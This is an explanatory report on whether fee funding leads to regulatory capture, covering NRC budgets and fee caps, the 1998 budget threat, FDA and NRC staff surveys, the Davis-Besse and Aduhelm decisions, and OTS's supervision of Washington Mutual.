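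The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost staff in 2025 mainly through the federal resignation program and other voluntary departures, not because it forecast less work. The reactor safety program accounted for 96 of the 121 direct posts lost. Fee revenue did not prevent these losses, nor did it prevent staff losses at the FDA that year. The NRC's total budget for fiscal 2026 still rose by $27.4 million, mostly for advanced reactor reviews and construction for an office move. In its power reactor budget, the agency reduced spending on oversight by "streamlining" tasks such as inspecting suppliers and evaluating events at plants.

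The budget has also shrunk over a longer period, from $1,015 million in fiscal 2015 to $971.5 million in fiscal 2026. Consumer prices rose by more than a third in that time, so the later budget buys about 30 percent less.

Further reductions are likely. The administration, citing efficiency, requested roughly 8 percent less funding for the nuclear safety program in fiscal 2027, according to E&E News' *NRC members called back to Capitol Hill*. The NRC also scaled back its main inspection program in early 2026. At the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a senator who had long supported such a change welcomed the savings in staff and money. Representative Frank Pallone warned that a reorganization could leave nearly 40 percent of the reactor oversight staff "losing their jobs or being reassigned", Legis1 reported. That figure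 combines job losses with reassignments, and reassigned inspectors may still inspect plants.

### The 1998 budget threat

Critics of the NRC often trace its present attitude to Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who in 1998 chaired the subcommittee that wrote the agency's budget. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that Domenici threatened to gut the agency unless its chairman, Shirley Jackson, went easier on the industry, and that Jackson promptly complied. *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget* (2012), a web page by the campaign group San Onofre Safety, quotes the nuclear safety critic David Lochbaum, who put the threatened cut at 40 percent.

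NRC Chairman Jackson described the proposed staff cut in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), issued on June 3, the day before the Senate Appropriations Committee was to consider it. The proposal would have eliminated more than 700 of the agency's 2,934 staff, or about a quarter. More than 500 of them oversaw power plants. They made up nearly 40 percent of the people responsible for reactor safety, which is where the 40 percent figure comes from.

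A draft committee report justified the cut partly by comparing the NRC with its French and Japanese counterparts. Jackson objected that France had one national utility and three standard reactor designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs.

Congress then settled on a much smaller cut. Domenici reported the committee's bill, *S. 2138* (1998), on June 5. The Senate passed it 98 to 1 on June 18, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1999*. The bill gave the NRC $470.8 million, 3.6 percent less than the president had requested, and the House version was 4.3 percent below the request. Jackson expected the Senate's figure to eliminate about 170 posts by the end of fiscal 2000, a quarter of the number first proposed.

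Jackson's statement and letters show that the pressure worked, though they do not mention an ultimatum. In a July 29 letter published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Jackson told Domenici that the agency had taken actions "responsive to Congressional concerns", including cutting back reactor inspection and oversight, reducing some safety research, and ending studies of past experience with nuclear materials. Jackson called the House and Senate bills "a catalyst" for a new approach to regulation in the next budget.

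The industry wanted many of the same changes. Jackson remarked in June that the industry had long made several of the committee's complaints. In July the industry's main association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, brought the NRC its own proposal for overseeing reactors (slides by NRC historian Wellock, *Near Death*). The institute's president, Joe Colvin, told a U.S. Senate hearing on July 30 that the NRC was spending effort on matters of little importance to safety. He complained especially about a steep rise in enforcement actions (Newswise, *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*, 1998).

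At that hearing the NRC conceded that it might have set too low a threshold for its least serious class of formal violation, and said it had changed one of the criteria. It promised to reduce the work of responding to minor violations and to let plants make more changes without its approval. Investors had noticed the change by early 1999, when a Nuclear Energy Institute newsletter (1999) quoted the brokerage PaineWebber's view that nuclear regulation was "changing rapidly and for the better". In 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which relies more on measurable performance and concentrates inspections on the largest risks.

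The threat probably sped up these reforms rather than starting them. The NRC had begun a broad review of its work in 1995, and in 1996 it commissioned an outside study of how it rated plants. In 1997 GAO criticized it for the opposite fault, acting too late when a plant's performance declined. Objective measures of performance could address both GAO's criticism and the industry's, but fewer inspections and less attention to minor violations addressed only the industry's.

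Under Carpenter and Moss's test of capture, there is good evidence that the industry acted deliberately and that regulation shifted toward what it wanted. Harm to the public is harder to establish. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2000) praised "a rejuvenated NRC" and cited a steep fall in workplace accidents at plants since 1980. But most of that fall came before the reforms, and worker injuries are a poor measure of the risk of a reactor accident. The severe corrosion found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002 gives some reason to doubt the new system.

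No licensee withheld fees, so the threat did not come through them. But because fees then covered nearly all of the NRC's budget, licensees would get most of the savings from a cut.

Complaints about the fees themselves had a milder result. Jackson acknowledged in her letter that licensees, members of Congress and the commissioners were concerned about charging licensees for work that did not serve them. The NRC supported the Senate's plan to take part of its budget off the fees. Starting in fiscal 2001, Congress gradually lowered the share of the budget recovered through fees to 90 percent, which changed who paid for the agency without requiring it to do less.

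### NEIMA's limits and what licensees contest

NEIMA, the 2019 law that set the present fee formula, also requires the NRC to keep corporate support (its overhead) to about 30 percent of its requested budget, as far as practicable. In fiscal 2026, corporate support and the inspector general's office together made up 32 percent of the total budget.

A limit of this kind favors reviewers and inspectors over administration, but it can also make a budget cut larger. Suppose an agency with a 30 percent limit spends $300 million of its $1,000 million budget on overhead, and Congress removes $100 million from its direct work. Overhead is now a third of the remaining $900 million. To get back to 30 percent, the agency must also cut about $43 million from overhead, even if its rent has not changed.

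NEIMA's ceiling on each reactor's annual fee has had less effect so far. In fiscal 2026 the NRC could have collected another $93 million from reactors before reaching the ceiling. The amount Congress appropriated was a much tighter limit. However, the NRC now publishes an estimate of the coming reactor fee with its budget request, so owners can see what a larger budget would cost each of them while Congress is still considering it.

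In comments on the fiscal 2026 fee rule, fee payers objected to the size of the NRC's budget, and several questioned how the agency draws it up. Some noted that the NRC had become more efficient at work it bills by the hour, and asked for the same effort on work that annual fees cover. A fuel company might have a narrower concern, such as whether the fee categories match the safety rules for different levels of uranium enrichment. None of the 16 topics in the NRC's summary of the comments was a request for weaker safety standards or fewer inspections, but a smaller budget can still lead to fewer inspections.

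### Executive Order 14300 and the fee caps

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which calls on the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale and streamline its public hearings. The order also calls for fixed deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping existing ones running, with fixed caps on service fees to enforce the deadlines. The NRC may extend a deadline only if the applicant is at fault.

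The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described the order's authority in different ways. In its proposed rule of March 2026, it wrote that the order "requires" caps, but in the final rule of June, it wrote that the order "states a policy". Yet the NRC (2026) told members of Congress in June 10 letters that it was setting the caps "as directed by" the order. The wording matters because the NRC is an independent commission that is supposed to make its own judgments about regulation, but in practice the order was the reason for the rule.

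The caps took effect on October 1, 2026, and apply to reviews that end in a final safety evaluation, the NRC's written assessment of whether a proposal is safe. The table shows some of the caps, in millions of dollars. A combined license lets a company build and run a reactor.

| Review | Cap at the full hourly rate | Cap for advanced reactors | Staff hours implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design certification, no earlier approvals | 33.6 | 17.0 | 90,700 |
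| Combined license, no earlier approvals | 30.1 | 14.6 | 85,000 |
| Combined license, design and site already approved | 15.0 | 7.7 | 40,000 |
| Operating license | 21.7 | 10.7 | 60,000 |
| Construction permit | 18.3 | 10.0 | 45,500 |
| Early site permit | 8.1 | 4.8 | 18,000 |
| Reactor license renewal | 5.4 | none | – |
| Restart of a closed reactor | 3.1 | none | – |

The hours in the last column follow from the two caps, which differ only in the hourly rate. For a combined license with no earlier approvals:

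($30,145,000 − $14,590,000) ÷ ($337 − $154) = 85,000 hours

At $337 an hour, this comes to $28.6 million. The other $1.5 million pays for contractors. A direct employee provides 1,481 productive hours a year, so the cap allows about 57 staff-years, or 38 people working full time for 18 months.

These amounts are upper limits. When the NRC accepts an application, it must set a lower "tailored" cap if it expects the review to take less work. Applications it accepted before October 2026 also get tailored caps. The NRC based the general caps on the cost of past reviews, adjusted for inflation. It left out unusual cases, such as reviews with a careless applicant, and allowed for savings it expects from new procedures.

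The NRC will go on reviewing an application after it reaches the cap. It can raise the cap only for "applicant failure", which has to meet three conditions:

- a diligent applicant could reasonably have prevented the problem;
- the NRC did not cause it;
- it will cause substantial delays or require significantly more resources.

A government shutdown does not count as applicant failure. If the applicant is not at fault, the NRC has promised not to charge the applicant or other licensees for the extra hours, so taxpayers pay for them. The agency notes that the law requires full cost recovery only as far as practicable and lets the commissioners exclude activities from the fees.

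Suppose a combined license review takes 95,000 hours instead of 85,000, through no fault of the applicant. The extra 10,000 hours cost $3.37 million, which the cap shifts from the applicant to taxpayers. The NRC's budget for the year is the same with or without the cap.

### How a cap changes incentives

The NRC's main argument for fee caps is that they make fees predictable. A company that knows the most it can owe can plan and raise money more easily, which matters most to start-ups. The agency also expects caps to make its staff identify important safety issues early and watch their hours more closely.

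Some commenters predicted that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap, and that applicants would have less reason to cooperate promptly. Others questioned whether the NRC could legally continue a review without recovering its cost. The NRC rejected these objections, but it based its reply about incentives on its expectations rather than on experience with caps.

An overrun does not reduce the NRC's budget, so the cap gives the agency no direct financial reason to hurry. Its managers are still under pressure, because they must explain overruns to a White House and a Congress that want faster approvals. A reviewer who discovers a new problem after 84,000 hours can pursue it and exceed the cap, drop it, recommend refusal, or argue that the applicant caused it. FDA deadlines led to refusals as well as hurried approvals, so a nuclear cap would not necessarily make reviewers more lenient.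 The danger to the public is that a reviewer would drop the problem, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

The cap also changes applicants' incentives. A company that answers questions slowly or badly pays for the additional hours until it reaches the cap, but after that it pays only if the NRC proves the company was at fault. Both sides therefore have more reason to argue about who caused a delay. An applicant can dispute a cap within 45 days of the NRC's letter setting or raising it.

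Work may also move to stages that the caps do not cover. Work counts toward a cap only after the NRC accepts a complete application, so earlier advice and the completeness check are uncapped. Commenters asked the NRC to start counting at submission, but the agency refused because it cannot estimate the work until it has a complete application. Reviewers who fear an overrun could therefore ask more of their questions before acceptance, which might improve applications but would leave the company's total bill less predictable than the cap suggests.

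How much this affects reviews will depend on the tailored caps. Some commenters thought certain general caps were too high, and a cap that reviewers never approach would change little. A tailored cap based on too low an estimate could create much more pressure. The caps may also attract more applications, as the NRC acknowledged and GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) repeats. The agency would then have to review more applications with fewer staff and a limit on the hours it can bill for each.

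### Whether hourly billing makes reviews slow

The NRC's figures give little support to the common complaint that, under the old system, an agency paid by the hour has no reason to finish. Its staff greatly reduced the hours they needed for license renewals while still billing for every hour. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, expected service fees fell by 8 percent although the hourly rate rose by 6 percent, which implies about 13 percent fewer billed hours. This drop is only rough evidence against padded bills, because the government shutdown and the discount for advanced reactors account for part of it.

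A weakness of hourly billing is that the applicant bears the risk of a long review and the NRC gains nothing by limiting its hours.

For a large plant, the license review fee is a modest part of what the owner pays the NRC. A reactor that paid the current annual fees of $5.879 million for 40 years would pay $235 million, almost eight times the highest cap for a combined license. The review fee matters more to the developer of a very small reactor, whose annual fee is lower because it varies with power. The general caps do not vary with size. Commenters objected, and the NRC answered that it expected to set lower, tailored caps for simpler designs.

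Delay is a separate problem from cost. In 1998 the NRC planned to take about 36 months for its first license renewals, including a public hearing, while a House committee wanted a two-year limit. A company cannot shorten such a review by paying more, and changing how the NRC bills would not remove the hearing. Deadlines and extra staff are more likely to save time, although deadlines alone might make the review less thorough.

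### Pressure from payers, Congress and the president

Licensees were most successful at using the fee system to reduce their own bills. They gained a lower recovery rate after 2000, a limit on reactor fees, and a discount and caps for some applicants. Each measure shifted more of the cost to taxpayers or limited what the NRC could charge, but none let a company withhold money to punish the agency for a strict decision.

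In 1998, pressure on the NRC to inspect less and enforce fewer rules came through Congress. The industry argued for many of the same changes and would have saved money from budget cuts, but the threat of cuts had to come from an appropriations committee. The compulsory fee did not protect the NRC, because Congress still decided how much of the money the agency could spend.

Since 2025 the president has had more influence over the NRC than the companies that pay its fees. The resignation program reduced the agency's staff, and E&E News reported that the White House has been reviewing the NRC's new rules. In opening remarks at the May 2026 hearing, a critical senator alleged that White House and Energy Department officials had formed a "steering committee" to shape the agency's priorities, and noted that the proposed budget would cut the NRC inspector general's funding by nearly a quarter (Senate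 Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026). The allegation about the committee comes from a political opponent and needs independent evidence. The fee caps are better documented, and they show that a president can use the fee schedule to pressure a regulator even when the companies that pay the fees cannot withhold them.

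## Staff surveys and investigations of single decisions

Outsiders rarely see a reviewer drop a safety concern, but colleagues may notice, and investigators can sometimes reconstruct what happened from emails and interviews. Surveys at the FDA and the NRC found that a sizable minority of staff felt pressure to approve products or doubted that they could safely disagree. They complained mostly about deadlines, workload, managers and politicians, and few of the published questions relate to who pays the agency. Investigators also criticized officials for accommodating a company in two disputed decisions, on the Davis-Besse reactor and the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The agencies' fee income did not depend on the outcome of either decision.

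### Pressure on drug reviewers

In 2002 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, surveyed the FDA's drug reviewers at the request of the drug center's director. About 846 reviewers could fill in the anonymous online questionnaire, and 401 (47 percent) did. The inspector general published the results in *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003).

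| Reviewers' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Confident in the FDA's decisions on whether drugs work | 78% |
| Confident in its decisions on whether drugs are safe | 64% |
| Six months is too short for a priority review | 58% |
| Ten months is too short for a standard review | 25% |
| Time for in-depth review had got worse (staff with five or more years' service) | 40% |
| Little or no room for differing scientific opinions | 21% |
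| Had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations | 18% |

The last question was whether reviewers had ever felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. A reviewer who felt pressure once in ten years therefore counts the same as one who felt it every month. The question also did not cover the source of the pressure, which could have been a company, a manager or an approaching deadline.

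The two answers about review time are better evidence of the cause. The same reviewers were more than twice as likely to object to the six-month deadline as to the ten-month one. Both deadlines applied under the same fee program, so this complaint was about the deadline rather than who paid.

The inspector general also blamed time pressure and workload, and suggested that reviewers kept quiet about disagreements for fear of slowing a review. Investigators found only one documented disagreement in the reviews of the 15 drugs with new active ingredients that the center approved in fiscal 2001. Companies submitted 27 percent of their label changes for those drugs in the last two weeks of review. These late changes fit the suspicion of Carpenter's team that hurried work on labels explains some of the later safety problems.

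But reviewers said in interviews that they did not ignore important data to meet deadlines. The inspector general's office had no evidence of a threat to public health, though it had not looked for any. It suggested that the FDA consider allowing one or two more months for some reviews, and the FDA broadly agreed with the report.

Advocates sometimes made the results sound worse than they were. The *FDA Scientist Survey Summary* from PEER, a group that represents public employees, says that 66 percent of respondents lacked confidence in the FDA's monitoring of drugs already on sale. That figure includes 47 percent who were "somewhat confident" and 19 percent who were "not at all confident".

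### The 2006 and 2011 surveys

In 2006 PEER and the Union of Concerned Scientists, another advocacy group, mailed a questionnaire to 5,918 FDA scientists and got 997 replies, a response rate of 17 percent. They repeated the inspector general's question about pressure to approve drugs, and 19 percent of the drug center's respondents said yes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS 2006 Food and Drug Administration Survey* (2006) presents the similarity to the earlier 18 percent as a sign that the results are reliable. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, but unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer both surveys.

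A simple calculation shows how much the missing answers could matter. About 72 of the 401 people who answered in 2002 reported pressure. If none of the others had felt any, the share among all 846 would be

72 ÷ 846 ≈ 9 percent,

and if all of them had, it would be 61 percent.

| Survey of the drug center | Asked | Answered | Reported pressure | Possible range for everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
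| Inspector general, 2002 | 846 | 401 | 18% | 9–61% |
| Advocacy groups, 2006 | 1,303 | 219 | 19% | 3–86% |

Neither extreme is likely, but the 2006 survey does little to narrow the range. The drug center's own survey in 2000 is a better check. The center wrote to a random sample of 188 reviewers, and 72 percent answered. A third of those who answered did not feel comfortable expressing differing opinions, so the reluctance to disagree was probably not confined to a few disgruntled volunteers.

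The 2006 questionnaire also asked scientists from across the FDA whether they knew of cases of improper interference. The shares below combine the answers "many", "some" and "few" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* (2006).

| Source of interference | Knew of at least a few cases |
|---|---|
| Commercial interests | 47% |
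| Political appointees at the FDA or its parent department | 43% |
| Members of Congress | 38% |
| Advocacy groups and other non-governmental interests | 38% |
| Political appointees elsewhere in government | 32% |

Scientists reported pressure from companies most often, but perhaps only because of how the questions were worded. The question about companies covered attempts to change a decision as well as successes, while for politicians, scientists were asked whether they had "inappropriately injected themselves". Several scientists may also have been thinking of the same well-known case. Lack of money was a more common complaint, with 70 percent disagreeing that the FDA had enough resources to do its job.

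The FDA's food scientists are a rough comparison, because taxes pay for almost all of their program. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Food and Drug Administration Scientists' Survey* (2006), 72 percent of them were "not at all confident" that the agency protected the public from the risks of dietary supplements. Only 29 percent of drug center respondents were that pessimistic about the monitoring of drugs on sale. The questions differ, and the law gives the FDA much less power over supplements than over drugs. Still, staff can lack confidence in an agency's work even when industry doesn't pay for it.

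The Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed the FDA again in 2011, sending questionnaires to 7,043 scientists and receiving 997 replies, the same number as in 2006. According to *Voices of Scientists at the FDA* (2011), 694 respondents agreed that the FDA's leaders were as committed to product safety as to bringing products to market, up from 476 in 2006. Drug companies paid fees throughout those years, so something else must have changed, such as the agency's leaders, its legal powers or the kind of scientist who replied.

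In 2011, 40 percent of respondents still thought that business interests had too much influence on FDA decisions, and 55 percent thought the same of political interests. RAPS's *Study of FDA Staff Scientists* reports that only 11.5 percent named industry influence as the greatest barrier to timely decisions, while 25.7 percent named scientific uncertainty or disagreement. The FDA's chief scientist, Jesse Goodman, pointed out that few people had answered either survey, according to GBH's *FDA Scientists Feel a Little Better About Where They Work* (2012).

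### Surveys of nuclear regulators

The NRC's inspector general has better data, from seven surveys of the agency's whole workforce between 1998 and 2020. Response rates ranged from 53 to 87 percent. The surveys ask mostly about management, working conditions and commitment to safety. The 2020 survey had 13 topics, and neither fees nor pressure from licensees was among them.

NRC employees were much happier by the spring of 2002. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *OIG 2002 Survey of NRC's Safety Culture and Climate* (2002) reports higher scores than in 1998 on every topic covered by both surveys. The smallest rise, three points, was on a topic that included the agency's commitment to public safety. On that topic, the NRC also scored eight points below the average for American employers. In interviews before the survey, some employees worried that private industry was gaining influence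 and that the agency was losing power to regulate. Improving morale did not mean that the agency was catching serious problems, since it had learned of the corrosion at Davis-Besse only weeks before the survey.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) found that scores had fallen since 2015 on all 12 comparable topics, the largest drop between consecutive surveys. Agreement that management's decisions were consistent with the NRC's mission fell by 13 points. When employees were asked to choose their two main worries about the agency's future, 64 percent picked the budget and 19 percent picked nuclear events.

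The fee rules cannot explain this decline, because licensees had to cover about 90 percent of the budget throughout the period. Shrinking staff numbers and repeated reorganizations are more likely causes. In focus groups, some employees feared that the new approach of concentrating reviews on the largest risks would weaken the NRC's attention to safety. Their leaders replied that it would make the agency more efficient without lowering its standards.

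Resident inspectors, who work full time at nuclear plants, gave lower scores than the rest of the agency on 10 of the 13 topics. They were especially critical of management and the recent changes. If daily contact with a plant's owner made officials content with lighter regulation, one might expect these inspectors to welcome the changes more than their colleagues did. But they may have disliked the changes for reasons unrelated to safety, such as poor communication from headquarters.

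Some NRC staff also fear speaking up. Utility Dive described an internal study from January 2018 in which employees said managers had passed them over for promotion after they used the agency's official channels for dissent. A culture that punishes disagreement could help an industry that wants lenient decisions, but it can develop however the agency is funded.

### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC warned reactor owners about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of some reactors. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the reactor's pressure could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape. The NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to keep running until March 31, 2002.

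On November 21 the NRC's staff sent the commissioners a draft order to close the plant by the end of the year. Eight days later the director of the reactor office decided that the plant could run until February 16 if FirstEnergy took extra precautions. After the shutdown, workers found cracks in the nozzles. In March they found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, down to a thin stainless steel lining. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a commercial American plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

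The NRC's inspector general reported on the delay in December 2002. The agency's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for all the commissioners nine days later. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) quotes and answers each of the inspector general's five findings.

| Inspector general's finding | Commissioners' reply |
|---|---|
| A wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown was a large part of the reason for the delay | Safety came first, and the expert staff agreed unanimously that the delay raised no significant safety concern |
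| Staff could not defend December 31 against a later date, though the director said the NRC could not assure safety without the inspections | The inspections were going to happen anyway, and only the date was in question |
| The NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant | The NRC does not require absolute proof and did not do so here |
| The director said he had never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a legal basis | No senior colleague recalled such doubts, and the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified waiting |
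| Staff did not fully understand the extra precautions or record the reasons for their decision | Partly correct |

The inspector general wrote that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Considering the owner's costs was not against the rules, and one of the NRC's performance goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden" on licensees. The two sides disagreed about whether officials had put that goal ahead of safety or had considered it only after satisfying themselves that the plant was safe.

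The commissioners had a good point about hindsight. The staff did not know about the corrosion when they agreed to the delay, and the cracks that workers later found were within the range the staff had predicted. But inspections are meant to find problems nobody yet knows about, so a correct prediction about cracks does not fully justify postponing one. The NRC's risk estimate was also flawed. It understated the danger and still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC (2004) complained in a letter about GAO's draft report that GAO had not given a balanced account of the NRC's actions.

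Fees are an unlikely explanation for the delay. FirstEnergy owed the same annual fee whether the reactor ran in January or stood idle, so the NRC had no fee revenue to gain by delaying the shutdown. The agency's goal of reducing the burden on licensees is a more plausible cause. That goal resembles what Congress and the industry demanded in 1998, when senators threatened the NRC's budget, although the inspector general's findings do not cover its origin. A tax-funded agency with the same goal could have made the same decision.

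Investigators also examined the Davis-Besse decision because it went badly wrong. We can't tell how often the NRC gave an owner's costs this much weight without a record of every request for a delay, including requests it refused and delays that did no harm.

### Aducanumab

Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab in March 2019, after an early analysis predicted that they would fail. It then examined further data, which suggested that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. An FDA statistician also opposed approval.

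The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021, under the name Aduhelm, and three of the advisers resigned. The agency used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it has a measurable effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For Aduhelm, that effect was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the advisers to consider approval on that basis.

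In December 2022, staff of two House committees published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, which reported their investigation of how the FDA approved Biogen's drug Aduhelm. They called the process "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, but could not establish the full number because the FDA had not recorded them all. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's advisers, which the investigators thought gave too little space to disagreement within the FDA. The FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route and approved the drug in about three weeks.

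The FDA answered that it had based the decision on a scientific evaluation of the data. Its internal review had found the contacts with Biogen appropriate, and it said frequent discussion with companies was part of its job. Defenders could add that patients had no treatment that slowed the disease and that Biogen had to run another trial to confirm the benefit. These are reasons for close contact and some tolerance of uncertainty, but they do not justify the missing records.

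The application fee gave the FDA no reason to approve the drug, because the agency would have kept the fee after a refusal. The fee program could have influenced the decision less directly. Fees pay for meetings with companies, which the FDA promises in its commitment letters. But it makes those promises to every applicant, and the investigators criticized its work with Biogen because it was so unusual. Congress also wrote accelerated approval into law in the 2012 act that renewed the drug fees. But the FDA had created that route by regulation 20 years earlier, under pressure from AIDS activists, so the fees were not the reason it existed.

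The deadline probably influenced when the FDA decided. The agency had already extended its goal date by three months, and it approved the drug on the last day of the extension. But it could also have met the deadline by refusing approval, so the deadline does not explain why it approved the drug.

Pressure from patients is at least as plausible a cause as fees. No Alzheimer's drug with a new active ingredient had been approved since 2003, and the Alzheimer's Association, a large patient charity, campaigned for this one. Officials at a tax-funded agency would have faced the same pressure.

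The influence of career ties is harder to assess. In the 2011 survey, nearly a quarter of the FDA scientists who replied had once worked for a regulated industry or a group representing one. The health department's inspector general reported that about a quarter of the drug center's staff went to private industry in fiscal 2000 and 2001. This must mean a quarter of those who left, since only 5.5 percent of reviewers left in 2001. These moves might make officials sympathetic to companies, but they do not show that past or future jobs influenced anyone in this case.

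Aduhelm may not be typical either. In 2025 the same inspector general's office published a review of 24 drugs given accelerated approval and raised concerns about three, including Aduhelm. The European Medicines Agency provides a more direct test of the role of fees. It gets most of its money from company fees, as the FDA's drug program does, but it examined the same two trials and recommended against approval in December 2021.

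## Comparisons with other fee-funded regulators

Europe's rejection of aducanumab suggests that regulators that get a large share of their budgets from fees can still reach different decisions. Some other regulators collect fees on terms that give payers far more power than they have over the NRC or the FDA. The most worrying example is an American bank regulator whose largest payers could leave it for another agency.

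### Lenders that could change regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised American savings institutions, or thrifts, which mostly make home loans. According to the U.S. Treasury, it received no money from Congress and was funded mainly by the fees it charged them. A thrift could stop paying the OTS by exchanging its charter, its license to operate, for that of a national bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency would then supervise it and collect the fees.

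Countrywide Financial, a giant mortgage lender, moved the opposite way in November 2006, when it announced that it would give up its national bank charter and transfer $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* reported that the company wanted a simpler arrangement than answering to both the Comptroller and the Federal Reserve, but that some observers thought it also wanted a more tolerant regulator. The switch took effect in March 2007.

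Countrywide's move shows that a large lender could choose its supervisor, but not that OTS caused Countrywide's bad loans. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' final report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the SEC later accused the company's executives of hiding increasingly risky lending from 2005 to 2007. The Comptroller still supervised Countrywide's bank for most of that time. Neither the Comptroller nor OTS ever took public enforcement action against it.

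Washington Mutual (WaMu) is better evidence because OTS supervised it throughout. It was the agency's largest thrift and paid more than $30 million a year, or 12 to 15 percent of OTS's revenue. One reactor's annual fee is about 0.6 percent of the NRC's budget, so WaMu's share of its regulator's funding was at least 20 times as large. If a formal order had raised the chance of WaMu leaving by ten percentage points, OTS would have lost an expected $3 million a year. The fee schedule created a weak incentive in the other direction because troubled thrifts paid higher assessments, but OTS could collect the extra money only if the thrift stayed.

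OTS examiners found WaMu's problems early. They recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies between 2004 and 2008, and in some samples of loans from 2003, as many as 57.3 percent had critical errors. Yet until February 2008, OTS rated the bank 2 (fundamentally sound) on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) concluded that OTS should have lowered the rating sooner and taken formal enforcement action. OTS took only two informal actions, both in the year the bank failed. WaMu wrote the text of one of them, a board resolution, and an OTS regional director accepted it over his own staff's objections.

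OTS also limited access to WaMu's home loan files when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, wanted to review them. WaMu failed on September 25, 2008, with $307 billion in assets. The FDIC estimated that the failure could have cost its insurance fund $41.5 billion, nearly all the money it held. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank the same day, which spared the fund.

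This record comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test of capture, because the bank acted deliberately, the agency was lenient, and the public suffered. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) describes how OTS argued against stricter lending guidance and used WaMu's own data to show how much business the bank would lose. WaMu had calculated that the guidance would cut its lending by a third. The director of OTS called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email. A bank official also persuaded examiners to downgrade a formal criticism to a recommendation.

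Investigators were much less certain that fees were the reason. The Senate report called it "possible" that OTS held back because it depended on WaMu's money and feared the bank would switch regulators. It gave more space to a culture of deference, managers who did not support their examiners, and a habit of excusing risky loans as long as they were profitable. Eric Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, told an April 2010 hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the fees might have played a part but that he did not know. By then he had completed 17 reviews of failed institutions under OTS and the Comptroller, and had found slow enforcement at both.

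The FDIC's record complicates the case against fees. It had a direct financial interest in preventing bank failures, because its fund paid for them, and it saw the risk at WaMu earlier than OTS. It also ordered a smaller lender, Fremont, to stop subprime lending in March 2007. But it did not challenge WaMu's satisfactory rating until 2008, partly because the bank was still profitable, and it never used its own enforcement power there.

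Ronald Cathcart, a former risk officer at Washington Mutual, had also worked at a bank supervised by the Comptroller of the Currency, and he found the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) much more lenient. Both agencies were funded by fees, so fee funding alone cannot explain the difference. OTS may have been more lenient because it depended so heavily on one lender, or because its leaders trusted banks to correct themselves.

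The official inquiry into the financial crisis blamed the freedom to choose a supervisor for "a race to the weakest supervisor", as quoted in ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but American banks can still change supervisors by switching between a national and a state charter.

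### European and British medicines regulators

Drug companies have no such choice in the United States, and they pay a smaller share of the FDA's costs than of most other regulators'. *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, compared six drug regulators. The figures are for 2020 or 2021, and the approval rate is the share of decisions on new medicines that were favorable.

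| Regulator | Share of budget from industry | Approval rate | Approvals through a faster route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% |
| European Medicines Agency | 89% | 88% | 50% |
| United Kingdom (MHRA) | 86% | 98.5% | 36% |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 26% |
| United States (FDA, human drugs) | 65% | 69% | 68% |
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% |

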